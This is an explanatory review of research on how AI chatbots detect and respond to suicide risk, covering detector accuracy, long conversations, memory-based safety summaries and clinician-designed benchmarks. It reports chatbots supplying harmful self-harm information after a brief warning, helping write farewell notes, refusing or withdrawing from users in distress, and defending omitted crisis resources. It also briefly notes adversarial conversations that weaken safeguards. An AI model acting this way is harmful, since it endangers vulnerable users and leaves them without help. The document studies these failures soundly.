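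| Any suicidal ideation | 60 Reddit posts a round (Byun and colleagues) | 0.64, then 0.81 with clearer rules |
| Type of problem, from seven options | 94 messages (Lyu and colleagues) | 0.79 |
| Whether the person needs crisis resources | The same 94 messages | 0.59 |
| Exact severity | The same 94 messages | 0.51 |

Labellers agreed almost perfectly when the question was yes or no and the text was explicit. In the Verily dataset, 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the other messages were about topics such as appointments and insurance. Lyu and colleagues' clinicians had the harder task of rating severity. They gave the same rating to only 59 of 94 messages, though they were within one level of each other on 89. Krishnan and colleagues' high agreement figure is based on just 20 posts, and a single psychiatrist labelled the other 496.

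Psychiatrists also disagree when they diagnose patients in person. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), field trials of the current American diagnostic manual found kappas, which measure agreement between raters, of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. Clinicians may agree more easily on what a chatbot did. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians who rated chatbots' behaviour in simulated conversations reached 0.77 on a similar measure.

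A detector that matches one clinician's severity ratings almost perfectly has learned that clinician's habits, and a second clinician might disagree with much of its output. Increasingly, LLMs assign the training and test labels instead of clinicians. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) used 206 expert-rated messages to choose the LLM that labelled its test set. Byun and colleagues had three LLMs vote on the labels for about 4,000 training posts.

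Almost none of these datasets record what happened to the writer. Reddit users post under pseudonyms, and researchers remove names and addresses from hotline calls, so they usually can't link a text to a hospital or death record. Krishnan and colleagues say that their labels measure agreement with an expert's reading of a post, not suicide risk.

Bloom and colleagues knew which teenagers in their study had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Those teenagers had about three times the odds of writing seriously about their own suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but they joked about suicide no more often than the others. This is some reason to discount jokes, but it only links language to past suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Bloom and colleagues say nobody yet knows which kinds of suicidal language, if any, predict danger in the short term.

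### How often detectors are wrong

CRADLE Bench used Reddit posts, and the Verily study used mostly simulated messages. Two other evaluations used real conversations with people seeking help. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection* (Deng, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested 64 LLMs on transcripts of calls to a psychological hotline in Hangzhou, China. Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 conversations with Ash and had clinicians read a random 600 of them without knowing what the software had flagged.

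| Test | Share of true cases | Sensitivity | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRADLE Bench, 600 Reddit posts, GPT-5 | 72% of labels were a crisis of some kind | 87% of all labels | About 83% of the labels it gave were right |
| Verily filter, 1,800 simulated messages | 50% | 99% | Specificity 99% |
| Verily filter, 794 outside messages | 50% | 98% | Specificity 86% |
| Hangzhou hotline, 540 calls, best LLM | 50% high-risk | F1 score of 0.91 | Human operators scored 0.90 |
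| Ash audit, 600 random conversations, LLM judge | 1% | 6 of 6 cases | Specificity 99%, but 5 of 11 flags were wrong |

The CRADLE figures cover every kind of crisis, so they aren't error rates for suicide alone. The suicide-related mistakes that Byun and colleagues describe were mostly about severity. For instance, GPT-5 labelled a post as active ideation although the writer only hoped to die in their sleep. The dataset's threshold for active ideation is unusually high. Only levels 4 and 5 of the C-SSRS count as active, while levels 1 to 3 count as passive, including thoughts of killing oneself with a method in mind. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer for 14 posts because its content filter blocked them. A majority vote of three leading models did better than any one of them and found 90% of the labels.

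The scores may be slightly too high. An expert rechecked only the 131 posts where the human labels differed from the outputs of GPT and Claude, so any human mistakes that the models shared stayed in the data.

Nelson and colleagues' filter is an LLM with detailed clinical instructions. Its near-perfect first result has the same weakness as the case-control studies of health records, because it is easy to tell a suicidal message from a question about insurance. On the outside messages, which came from a safety dataset published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, the filter wrongly flagged 14% of the messages that were not crises, up from less than 1%. If 2% of a service's messages were crises, 72% of flags would be right based on the first result, and about 12% based on the second. Nelson and colleagues conclude that a human should check the filter's alerts.

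OpenAI's moderation tool caught 42% of the crises in Verily's messages and 88% of those in the NVIDIA messages. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Verily's messages included problems such as neglect and psychosis, which the tool has no matching category for, while the NVIDIA messages were about suicide and self-harm.

The hotline calls are harder to assess because they average 33 minutes and about 6,500 words, and the transcripts contain speech recognition errors. The best LLMs still did about as well as trained operators who read the same transcripts. The operators were a little better at recognising suicidal ideation (0.91 against 0.88), and the LLMs were about equal on plans and overall risk. Deng and colleagues suggest that LLMs are good at finding scattered details in long texts. A small model that the team trained on 520 earlier calls reached 0.89 on ideation, better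 than any of the larger models prompted with instructions.

A chatbot company might not get the same results. The hotline's operators assess suicide risk during the call, so the transcripts often contain direct questions and answers about it, which many chatbot conversations lack. The researchers also balanced the data artificially, matching 270 high-risk calls with 270 others out of more than 21,000 that year. If the best model's precision and recall were both 0.91 on the balanced set, but one call in 50 were high-risk in practice, only about one in six of the calls it flagged would actually be high-risk.

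Deng and colleagues think the LLMs were poor at recognising depressed mood because text leaves out what callers convey through their voices. But *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models*, a study of 1,057 calls to the same hotline, found that adding the sound of the call to the text barely improved predictions.

The Ash audit is the only one of these tests with a realistic share of cases. An LLM judge checked each of the 20,000 conversations four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury. Ash's live classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found 80 real cases the classifier had missed. Even if all 456 were real, the classifier would have caught only 85% of the real cases among the 800.

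In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the chatbot had given crisis resources on its own. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. This is good evidence for using two detectors that work separately, because one often caught what the other missed.

The study by Stamatis and colleagues is weaker evidence about how many cases both missed. The judge caught all six cases in the random sample, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The researchers calculate that someone in need got no resources in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved someone in need, so this upper limit would still allow for a large share of misses. Four of the six researchers, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI. All the users had agreed to share their data, so they may differ from other users.

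### A deployed classifier that flags more than danger

Anthropic uses a small classifier to decide when its Claude.ai app shows a helpline banner. The classifier flags possible suicidal ideation and is designed to also flag fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's protocol also covers users who want advice on helping someone else in distress.

CRADLE Bench gives no crisis label to a post about a suicidal friend, so a detector that flagged it would lose points. Anthropic's classifier is meant to flag any moment when crisis resources might be useful, and a worried friend may well need a helpline's advice. Some evidence also suggests that people who write about others' suicidal thoughts are more likely to have had their own. In Bloom and colleagues' study, teenagers with a suicidal history had about three times the odds of writing about the suicidal thoughts of the person they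 were messaging, and of offering support.

Flagging broadly makes sense because a false alarm does little harm. A novelist who gets an unnecessary banner can ignore it, but the same flag would be a bad reason to call anyone's family. Anthropic's two descriptions of the system don't include the classifier's sensitivity or precision. The percentages the company publishes alongside them measure how well Claude replies, not how accurate the classifier is.

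### Language, dialect and age

Translation seems to harm detection less than one might expect, at least with long transcripts. When Deng and colleagues had the Chinese calls translated into English, one leading model's F1 score for overall risk fell from 0.91 to 0.89, and its score for ideation hardly changed. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) also got useful results from English translations. Its model was better at recognising high-risk callers than those with milder suicidal thoughts. According to the study, an average over both groups can hide poor results on the cases that matter.

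Detection methods are probably harder to transfer between languages when messages are short and full of slang, and such messages are difficult to classify even within one language. Bloom and colleagues' list had an F1 score of 0.68 among the high-risk teenagers and 0.40 in a younger group aged 8 to 16. Most of that drop probably comes from the lower base rate, since only 34 of the younger group's 54,221 entries were about suicide.

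There is little evidence on how dialect affects detection. The word list flagged entries by girls, White participants, younger adolescents and sexual or gender minorities more often than entries by others. The groups flagged less often may have written about suicide less or used words not on the list, and Bloom and colleagues could not tell which.

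## Long conversations and indirect signs

Some people in crisis never write a sentence that a detector could flag in isolation. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he hasn't slept properly since his divorce. An hour later, he mentions that his brother is worn out from checking on him. Three days after that, he opens a new chat and asks for help with a letter thanking his brother for everything. A moderation tool that scores one message at a time would probably flag none of these, even though together they would worry a friend.

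To catch this, software would have to recognise an indirect sign, keep track of it through a lot of other text, and connect it to a request in a different chat. Most studies test only one of these abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

### A statement deep in a transcript

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, measured how conversation length affects detection. They inserted 400 clinician-checked statements, some of which contained suicidal ideation, into eight transcripts, five from real psychotherapy and three synthetic, at depths of 0 to 200 speaker turns. Then 49 LLMs and eight clinicians judged whether suicidal ideation was present. The models made 1.4 million judgments.

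The study scored everyone by F1, whose formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Someone who catches 86% of the true cases and is right in 86% of their flags has an F1 score of 0.86. Someone who catches every case but is right in only three quarters of their flags gets the same score. A fall in F1 can therefore come from missed cases, false alarms or both.

F1 fell with depth in every family of models, including among the larger and newer models, which scored higher. The clinicians, by contrast, averaged 0.86 both at the start of a transcript and 200 turns in. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns, so the concern is what happens in longer conversations. There were only eight clinicians, and they labelled transcripts without being able to ask what the patient meant, as they could in a therapy session.

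Kalinich and colleagues extended the test to 1,500 turns for twelve of the best models and varied the content of the earlier conversation. The losses depended on that content, not on length alone, and were largest when the earlier text was adversarial, meaning designed to weaken a model's safeguards.

Restating the instructions helped a lot in ordinary therapy transcripts, raising F1 by a median of 0.12 and recovering 89% of what the models had lost. In the adversarial conversations, it raised F1 by 0.08 and recovered only 38%. Dividing each gain by the share recovered suggests typical losses of roughly 0.13 and 0.21. So in the therapy transcripts, the models could still understand the statements and seem mostly to have lost track of the task. That is fairly easy to fix, because a classifier that runs separately from the chatbot, like the one in Ash, can receive fresh instructions every time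 it checks a conversation.

In this test, the inserted statement contained the evidence, and the other turns were a distraction. The case of the man with the letter is different because the evidence is spread across his messages.

### Hints that add up

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested whether chatbots combine hints from several messages. They wrote eight scripts of five messages each, in which a user moved from general distress to acute suicide risk. The user became steadily more direct in four scripts and only hinted in the other four, with remarks that sounded like a farewell or denials that didn't fit the rest of the story. Three experts decided in advance by which message a chatbot should have urged the user to get help from people.

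The researchers then gave the scripts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, in three formats.

| What the chatbot received | Appropriate intervention in time |
|---|---|
| Each message alone, in a new chat | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Each message in turn, in one ordinary chat | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| All messages so far in one prompt, with an instruction to consider everything | 21 of 24 (88%) |

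The middle row reflects how people normally use chatbots. In that condition, the chatbots had all the earlier messages but did barely better than when they had none. Given the same messages in one prompt, they intervened in time in nearly nine out of ten cases, so they could recognise the danger once they considered the messages together.

The single prompt also came with that extra instruction, so Liu, Chen and colleagues can't tell what made the difference. Reminding a model of its task helped in Kalinich and colleagues' study, so the instruction may explain much of the difference. The sample is small, and the gap between the ordinary chat and the single prompt varied between products, from largest for Doubao to absent for ChatGPT. This suggests that developers can close it.

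Mpathic, a Seattle company that tests AI models, tried six leading models on longer conversations. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays for it, each 10 to 15 turns long, with both explicit and subtle signs of suicide risk. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, most models did fairly well when the risk was explicit, but almost all had trouble with subtler signs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. GeekWire reports that the models often recognised distress, but their replies fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a real crisis.

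Leading AI labs pay Mpathic to help them improve in this area, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the result agrees with those of researchers who have no such interest. In late 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested chatbots on conversations like those teenagers have. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* quotes the nonprofit's finding that replies were often appropriate in brief exchanges but performance "degraded dramatically" in longer ones. Developers have since replaced most of those models.

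Software often doesn't ask about an ambiguous sign when a clinician would. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared how an LLM and clinicians interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. The LLM picked up safety concerns more often than the clinicians did, but it was less than half as likely to explore the details. When a simulated patient mentioned passive suicidal thoughts, the LLM usually moved to another topic. A follow-up question might have revealed whether the patient also had a plan.

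*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes Sona, a mental health chatbot instructed to ask a direct safety question when several indirect signs occur together. The signs include hopelessness, feeling like a burden, giving possessions away, withdrawing from other people and becoming suddenly calm after a depression. The instructions require a combination because many people show one of these signs without being suicidal. Asking a question is also much less disruptive than sending an alert, since a user who isn't suicidal can say no and continue the conversation.

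### When the chatbot's replies get worse

The chatbot's own replies can also make things worse over a long conversation. If the chatbot agrees early on that a user's situation is hopeless, the user may express more hopelessness, and the chatbot may then agree with that too.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, using a testing system called SIM-VAIL. In 810 simulated conversations, one LLM played a user with depression, psychosis or another psychiatric vulnerability, and a second LLM scored each reply from the chatbot under test. Concerning behaviour tended to build up during the conversations, even though none lasted more than ten turns. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, and others recovered after concerning replies. The behaviour built up more gradually with depressed users than with manic or psychotic ones,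 so a test of only one or two messages would catch less of it.

The problem is probably less common in practice, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures and most real users aren't. Newer chatbots were safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models.

Chatbots do not always become less safe as a conversation gets longer. In a study covered by 404 Media, the chatbots that scored higher on safety became more cautious the longer they talked with simulated users who showed signs of delusion. Delusions are a different problem from suicidal thoughts, but the result shows that a longer conversation can also give a model more evidence that it should be careful.

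*The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* argues that safety tests should judge where a conversation is heading as well as what each reply contains. Someone might begin by saying that self-harm is the only thing that stops their thoughts, then slowly begin to name other ways of coping. A filter could flag several of those messages even though the conversation is going well. Another conversation might start with small talk and drift into increasingly detailed discussion of self-harm without any one reply breaking a rule.

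Judging where a conversation is heading is a sensible goal, but the direction is hard to label. The clinicians in Lyu and colleagues' study often disagreed about the severity of a single message, and they would probably find it no easier to agree on the direction of a whole conversation.

### Distress inside a writing task

A request for help with writing is an especially difficult kind of indirect sign. The evidence comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published an evaluation of 77 model versions from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between these models and 157 invented users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define.

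The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and were more likely than older ones to help users connect with people who could support them. Most of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested the writing was about the user's own death. In a few cases they helped write farewell notes to loved ones.

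Writing a suicide note is preparatory behaviour, so a person who asks for help with one may already have gone beyond thinking about suicide. But a novelist or someone dying of cancer might ask for nearly the same text. A model has to use what else these people have said to tell them apart, and Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that".

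Some failures happen after a model has detected the risk. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* describes replies in which a model encourages the user to seek support but also supplies the writing the user asked for. This is progress, because older models were more likely to supply it without expressing concern. But such replies would still pass a test that only checked whether they mentioned a helpline.

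Transluce had unusual access for an outside evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised patterns from real mental health conversations, which made the simulated users more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also let it compare their consumer apps with the versions for developers, which most researchers test. The apps were not generally safer than the developer versions, apart from their banners listing crisis resources.

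Transluce made many of its invented users difficult on purpose, so its results are better evidence of where models fail than of how often real users encounter those failures.

### Remembering earlier chats

The man made his last request in a new chat, so even a model that reads a whole conversation perfectly would see only a thank-you letter. The system needs some record of what he said three days earlier to connect it with the letter.

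The odds calculation for risk models shows how much a record could help. Suppose a hint multiplies the odds of suicidal planning or intent by 10. For an ordinary ChatGPT user, with a base rate of 0.15%, the hint raises the probability to about 1.5%. Now suppose another user talked about a suicide plan last week, which alone puts the probability at 10%. The same hint raises it to about 53%. Real signs overlap, so multiplying them like this exaggerates the effect, but the second user clearly needs a different reply.

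In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" for this purpose. These are short, factual notes about anything in earlier conversations that bears on a possible risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT might then refuse to give certain details, try to calm the situation or point the user toward help. OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long. It says they are not a general long-term memory and that ChatGPT doesn't use them to personalise its answers.

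OpenAI tested these changes, along with new training in using context, on conversations that it had made difficult on purpose. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. Across separate conversations they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI didn't publish the rates before or after the change, and an improvement of 50% could mean any of these:

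| Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 10% |

In the top row, ChatGPT still fails in seven difficult cases out of ten. In the bottom row, it fails in one.

The percentages limit how well ChatGPT could have performed before the update. Safe responses can't exceed 100% after it, so at most 67% of responses in the long conversations were safe before it, and at most 72% across separate ones. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the limits drop to 50% and 61%. ChatGPT therefore failed in at least a quarter of these difficult cases before the update, and perhaps in far more.

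The gains also don't show how often a summary makes ChatGPT too cautious with someone who is not at risk. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, which is reassuring about ordinary chats. Inaccurate summaries are a greater concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary attributed a fictional character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist, the mistake could also affect the novelist's later conversations.

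The Sona chatbot has a safeguard against this. After each conversation, a separate LLM reads the transcript and decides whether to alert a clinician. It also receives summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but Glasner and colleagues allowed it to raise an alert only if the current conversation contains some evidence of danger. This rule prevents an old or mistaken record from causing a phone call by itself. It could also prevent an alert about the thank-you letter, because the letter doesn't mention suicide.

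Any such record reduces users' privacy, because people tell chatbots things about suicide that they may have told nobody else. Users can turn off ChatGPT's memory, but according to OpenAI's help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, this doesn't switch off the safety features that draw on earlier conversations. Using a temporary chat doesn't switch them off either. Temporary chats stay out of a user's history, but OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

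McBain, who studied how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told 404 Media that companies should adopt age-appropriate privacy standards, including not retaining data or profiling users around mental health. A company that promises to delete data may be unable to do so. In 2025, a court hearing a lawsuit by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats that it would normally have deleted.

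Keeping records of users' suicidal thoughts could make detection worse. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that people often disclose these thoughts gradually because they are ashamed, afraid of intervention or unsure whether they can trust the listener. Someone who learns that a chatbot keeps such records may decide to say nothing.

On balance, a short-lived note seems justified if it only changes how the chatbot replies. The possible benefit is large, and a mistaken note would usually result in nothing worse than an overcautious answer. A note that could lead to a call to the user's family would need much stronger evidence. Acute suicidal states often pass quickly, so OpenAI could reduce the loss of privacy by deleting notes soon and publishing the deletion schedule. But a past suicide attempt remains a warning sign for years, and deleting notes after a few weeks would lose that information.

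## Tests of how chatbots respond to people in crisis

A chatbot that recognises a crisis still has to write a useful reply. It might detect that someone is suicidal but give only a stock apology, or comfort them without mentioning a crisis line. Researchers measure how often this happens by sending chatbots crisis messages, usually invented or taken from public datasets, and grading the replies.

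Chatbots did poorly in early tests. In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025), Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski sent 29 chatbots a series of messages, based on the C-SSRS, that expressed steadily rising suicide risk. None of the chatbots met the researchers' standard for an adequate response. Fifteen met a relaxed standard, and the other fourteen failed it, often because they didn't give an emergency number. Both chatbots and the tests have changed a lot since then.

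Many older safety tests counted a refusal as a success. That makes sense when someone asks for dangerous instructions, but a person who says they want to die may not have asked for anything dangerous, and refusing to talk to them is a failure.

### A checklist for each conversation

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI, is the largest recent test of chatbot replies. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of its 718 conversations, which cover 23 kinds of crisis, including suicide planning, self-injury, grief and psychosis. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

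Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 things that a good final reply should do. A language model drafted most of the checklists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the draft criteria, added many of their own, and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. Three LLM judges check the reply against each criterion, and the majority decides. The score is

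score = (*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *m* is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a user writes that everything feels heavy and there seems no point in trying. The chatbot responds kindly, suggests a breathing exercise and recommends "talking to a professional". With a checklist of three criteria, the grading might look like this:

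| Criterion | Weight | Judges that marked it as met | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the pain without treating the hopelessness as fact | 12 | 3 of 3 | 12 |
| Gives the number of the US crisis line, 988 | 18 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Suggests something that could ease the distress now | 10 | 2 of 3 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | | 22 |

The score is 22 ÷ 40, or 55%. With equal weights it would have been 67%, so the weights increase the penalty for leaving out a crisis line. A model's overall score is its average over all 718 conversations, each run three times.

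Rein and colleagues tested 25 models. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, the median model 71.4%, and the worst, Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%. The clinicians' own example answers scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the chatbots, could see the checklist as they wrote. The criteria are therefore achievable, but the 98.7% doesn't measure how well a counsellor would do without the checklist.

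Complete replies were rare. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%. Breaking the scores down by type of criterion shows where the models lost points:

| What the criteria check | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Contains nothing harmful | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
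| Recognises the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offers steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Says that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were very good at avoiding harmful or preachy replies and much weaker at giving practical help. The bottom row is the least worrying, because the drafting model put such a criterion in every checklist by default, and clinicians gave these criteria only about 5% of the total weight. The row above it is more serious, because the median model offered less than half of the calming steps that clinicians wanted. The best model offered three quarters of them, so current technology can do better.

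The models also scored about the same at every level of danger. They averaged 70.5% with users who were only thinking about harming themselves or others, 70.0% with those planning to, and 71.9% with those already acting.

### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

The most quoted result from DistressBench is that models missed at least one resource step specified by clinicians, such as naming a particular crisis service, in 35.3% of the cases where they had met every criterion for recognising the crisis. That was 12,824 of 36,337 cases across all models and runs. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

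It would be easy to read this as saying that chatbots abandon a third of the people they recognise as being in crisis, but they do not. Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of the 12,824 cases to see what help the chatbot had offered:

| Help offered in the 200 cases | Share |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help during the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
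| A crisis line or emergency service during the conversation | 77.0% |
| No route that suited the level of danger | 8.0% |
| No route to human help at all | 5.5% |

The 5.5% is a share of the cases with a missing step. As a share of all the conversations in which the model recognised the crisis, it is about 1.9% (35.3% × 5.5%). The sample had only 200 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between 1.1% and 3.4%. In most of the cases with a missing step, therefore, the model gave incomplete or generic advice, such as "reach out to someone you trust" when the clinicians wanted a crisis line.

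Part of the gap also comes from grading only the final reply. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier and did not repeat it. A user could still scroll up to find it, but someone whose distress has grown over three messages may need to hear it again.

Most of the points the models lost were on criteria they could apply when asked. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, one of their own that had failed a criterion and one by a clinician that had met it. The models usually rated their own reply as better, even though they could usually identify which reply met the criterion. Failures where a model could apply the criterion but did not prefer the reply that met it made up 85% of the lost weight. For the resource criteria, 39% of the models' explanations defended leaving the step out.

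The models might sometimes be right, since someone who vaguely wonders what the point is may feel brushed off by a crisis number. Rein and colleagues say that their experiment cannot settle whose judgment is better. Style also affected the models' choices. They preferred the reply that met the criterion 34% of the time when another model had written it, and 10% of the time when a clinician had.

### What happens when a model is told about the danger

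*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reply better when told that a message is suicidal, as they should if recognition is the main problem. The study used eight models, most of them small, and about 3,200 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. The models received each post in four ways: alone, with labels describing its content, with instructions from clinicians on how to respond, and with both labels and instructions. An LLM judge then checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information.

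The labels made the models less likely to refuse but did not reliably make their replies safer. On posts from the Reddit forum r/SuicideWatch, the share of replies with at least one fault rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 39% to 57%. With the labels, Google's Gemma 3 overlooked distress less often in one set of posts, but its rate of inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. The errors included irrelevant or unreliable support services and advice to escalate when that wasn't appropriate.

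The clinicians' instructions worked much better. They told the model how to acknowledge what the person had said, check on immediate safety and suggest suitable support. With these instructions alone, faults fell significantly in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. With both the instructions and the labels, faults fell in all 24, and on the Reddit posts only 2% to 3% of replies had a fault.

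The improvement may be somewhat exaggerated, because the instructions and the list of faults describe many of the same behaviours. The Reddit labels also identified themes such as loneliness and feeling like a burden, as well as marking the post as suicidal. Even so, the experiment is the most direct evidence that recognition and response are separate abilities. A company may gain very little from connecting a better classifier to its chatbot unless it also tells the chatbot what to do after a flag.

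### Simulating a whole conversation

DistressBench uses fixed user messages, which don't change in response to what the chatbot says. VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, uses a second LLM to play the user. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps.

First, the LLM takes on one of 100 personas, which specify traits such as age, suicide risk, past suicidal thoughts, isolation and willingness to disclose. Thirty personas are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk, to check for false alarms. The simulated user talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns and may leave early if the replies don't seem to help. Early versions of these users wrote long, grammatical messages and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the developers instructed them to write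 more like real people.

Next, an LLM judge answers up to 35 questions about the conversation, most of them yes or no. The questions cover five areas and start with the most dangerous failures in each. Once the judge finds a failure, it rates that area as either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and moves on to the next area. A chatbot earns "best practice" only if the judge finds no failures. This order lets readers trace a bad rating to a particular question.

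Finally, the software adds up the ratings separately for each area. There is no overall score, so a chatbot's warmth can't make up for poor referrals.

Bentley and colleagues checked an earlier version of the test against human judgment. Six clinicians employed by Spring Health rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three clinicians to each conversation. The reasons they gave for their worst ratings add up to this:

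| Area | Ratings of "high potential for harm", out of 270 | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects possible risk | 4 (1.5%) | Did not respond to signs of risk |
| Confirms the risk | 145 (54%) | Did not ask about suicidal thoughts or current safety |
| Guides the user to human care | 134 (50%) | Named no specific crisis service open at all hours |
| Holds a supportive conversation | 2 (0.7%) | Blamed the user, or validated too much |
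| Keeps to the limits of an AI | 37 (14%) | Diagnosed the user |

The chatbots almost never overlooked the risk, but in more than half of the ratings they failed to ask about it clearly. Without asking, a chatbot has little basis for deciding whether to give someone a therapist's number or tell them to call an ambulance.

In this test, the "high potential for harm" category is broad enough to include a chatbot that recommends professional help but doesn't also suggest that the user talk to someone they trust. Many of the 134 poor ratings for guidance therefore reflect the same kind of incomplete advice as the missing steps in DistressBench.

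Belli and colleagues have since run the current version on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Rein and colleagues cite a 2026 study led by Bentley, which also found that models were better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. The pattern has therefore appeared with different conversations, checklists and judges.

### Harmful replies and withdrawal

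*Between Help and Harm* measured how often chatbot replies encourage self-harm, which is much more dangerous than an incomplete reply. The study sent 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets to five models, three times each. An LLM judge rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

Harmful replies made up between 0.26% and 2.79% of each model's total. These averages are reassuring mainly because 60% of the messages were not about a crisis. The rates were higher where the danger was real:

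| Model | All messages | Suicidal ideation | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 0.35% | At most 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% |

Many of the harmful replies from Grok 4 Fast opened with a brief warning but then gave the dangerous information. All five models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. However, the large differences between models of similar age suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal. Models may still handle self-harm worse than other crises, since non-suicidal self-injury had the lowest average score of the 23 kinds of crisis in DistressBench.

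A model that recognizes a crisis well may not respond to it well. GPT-4o mini was the best of three models at matching experts' labels for the kind of crisis, but its own replies had the lowest average rating of the five models. It often told people in crisis that it was sorry and couldn't provide the help they needed. Such a reply doesn't count as harmful on the 5-point scale, but it gives a person little reason to keep looking for help.

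A chatbot can also withdraw more gradually. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo 2 32B, an open-source model. Each client disclosed seven known risk factors, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stressful event, one per message and in varying order. After every reply, the participant recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, suggested help and invited the client to say more.

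The model's replies almost always expressed empathy and told the client to seek support, but only 41% named a specific service and 14% invited further conversation. As the client disclosed more, the replies acknowledged the risk more often but invited the client to continue less often. By the seventh message, an invitation was only about 16% as likely as at the start.

The study doesn't show why. The number of risk factors rose with the length of the conversation, so the model might invite less talk in any long conversation, whatever the topic. Judd and colleagues tested only one model, and they caution that their rates may not apply to others.

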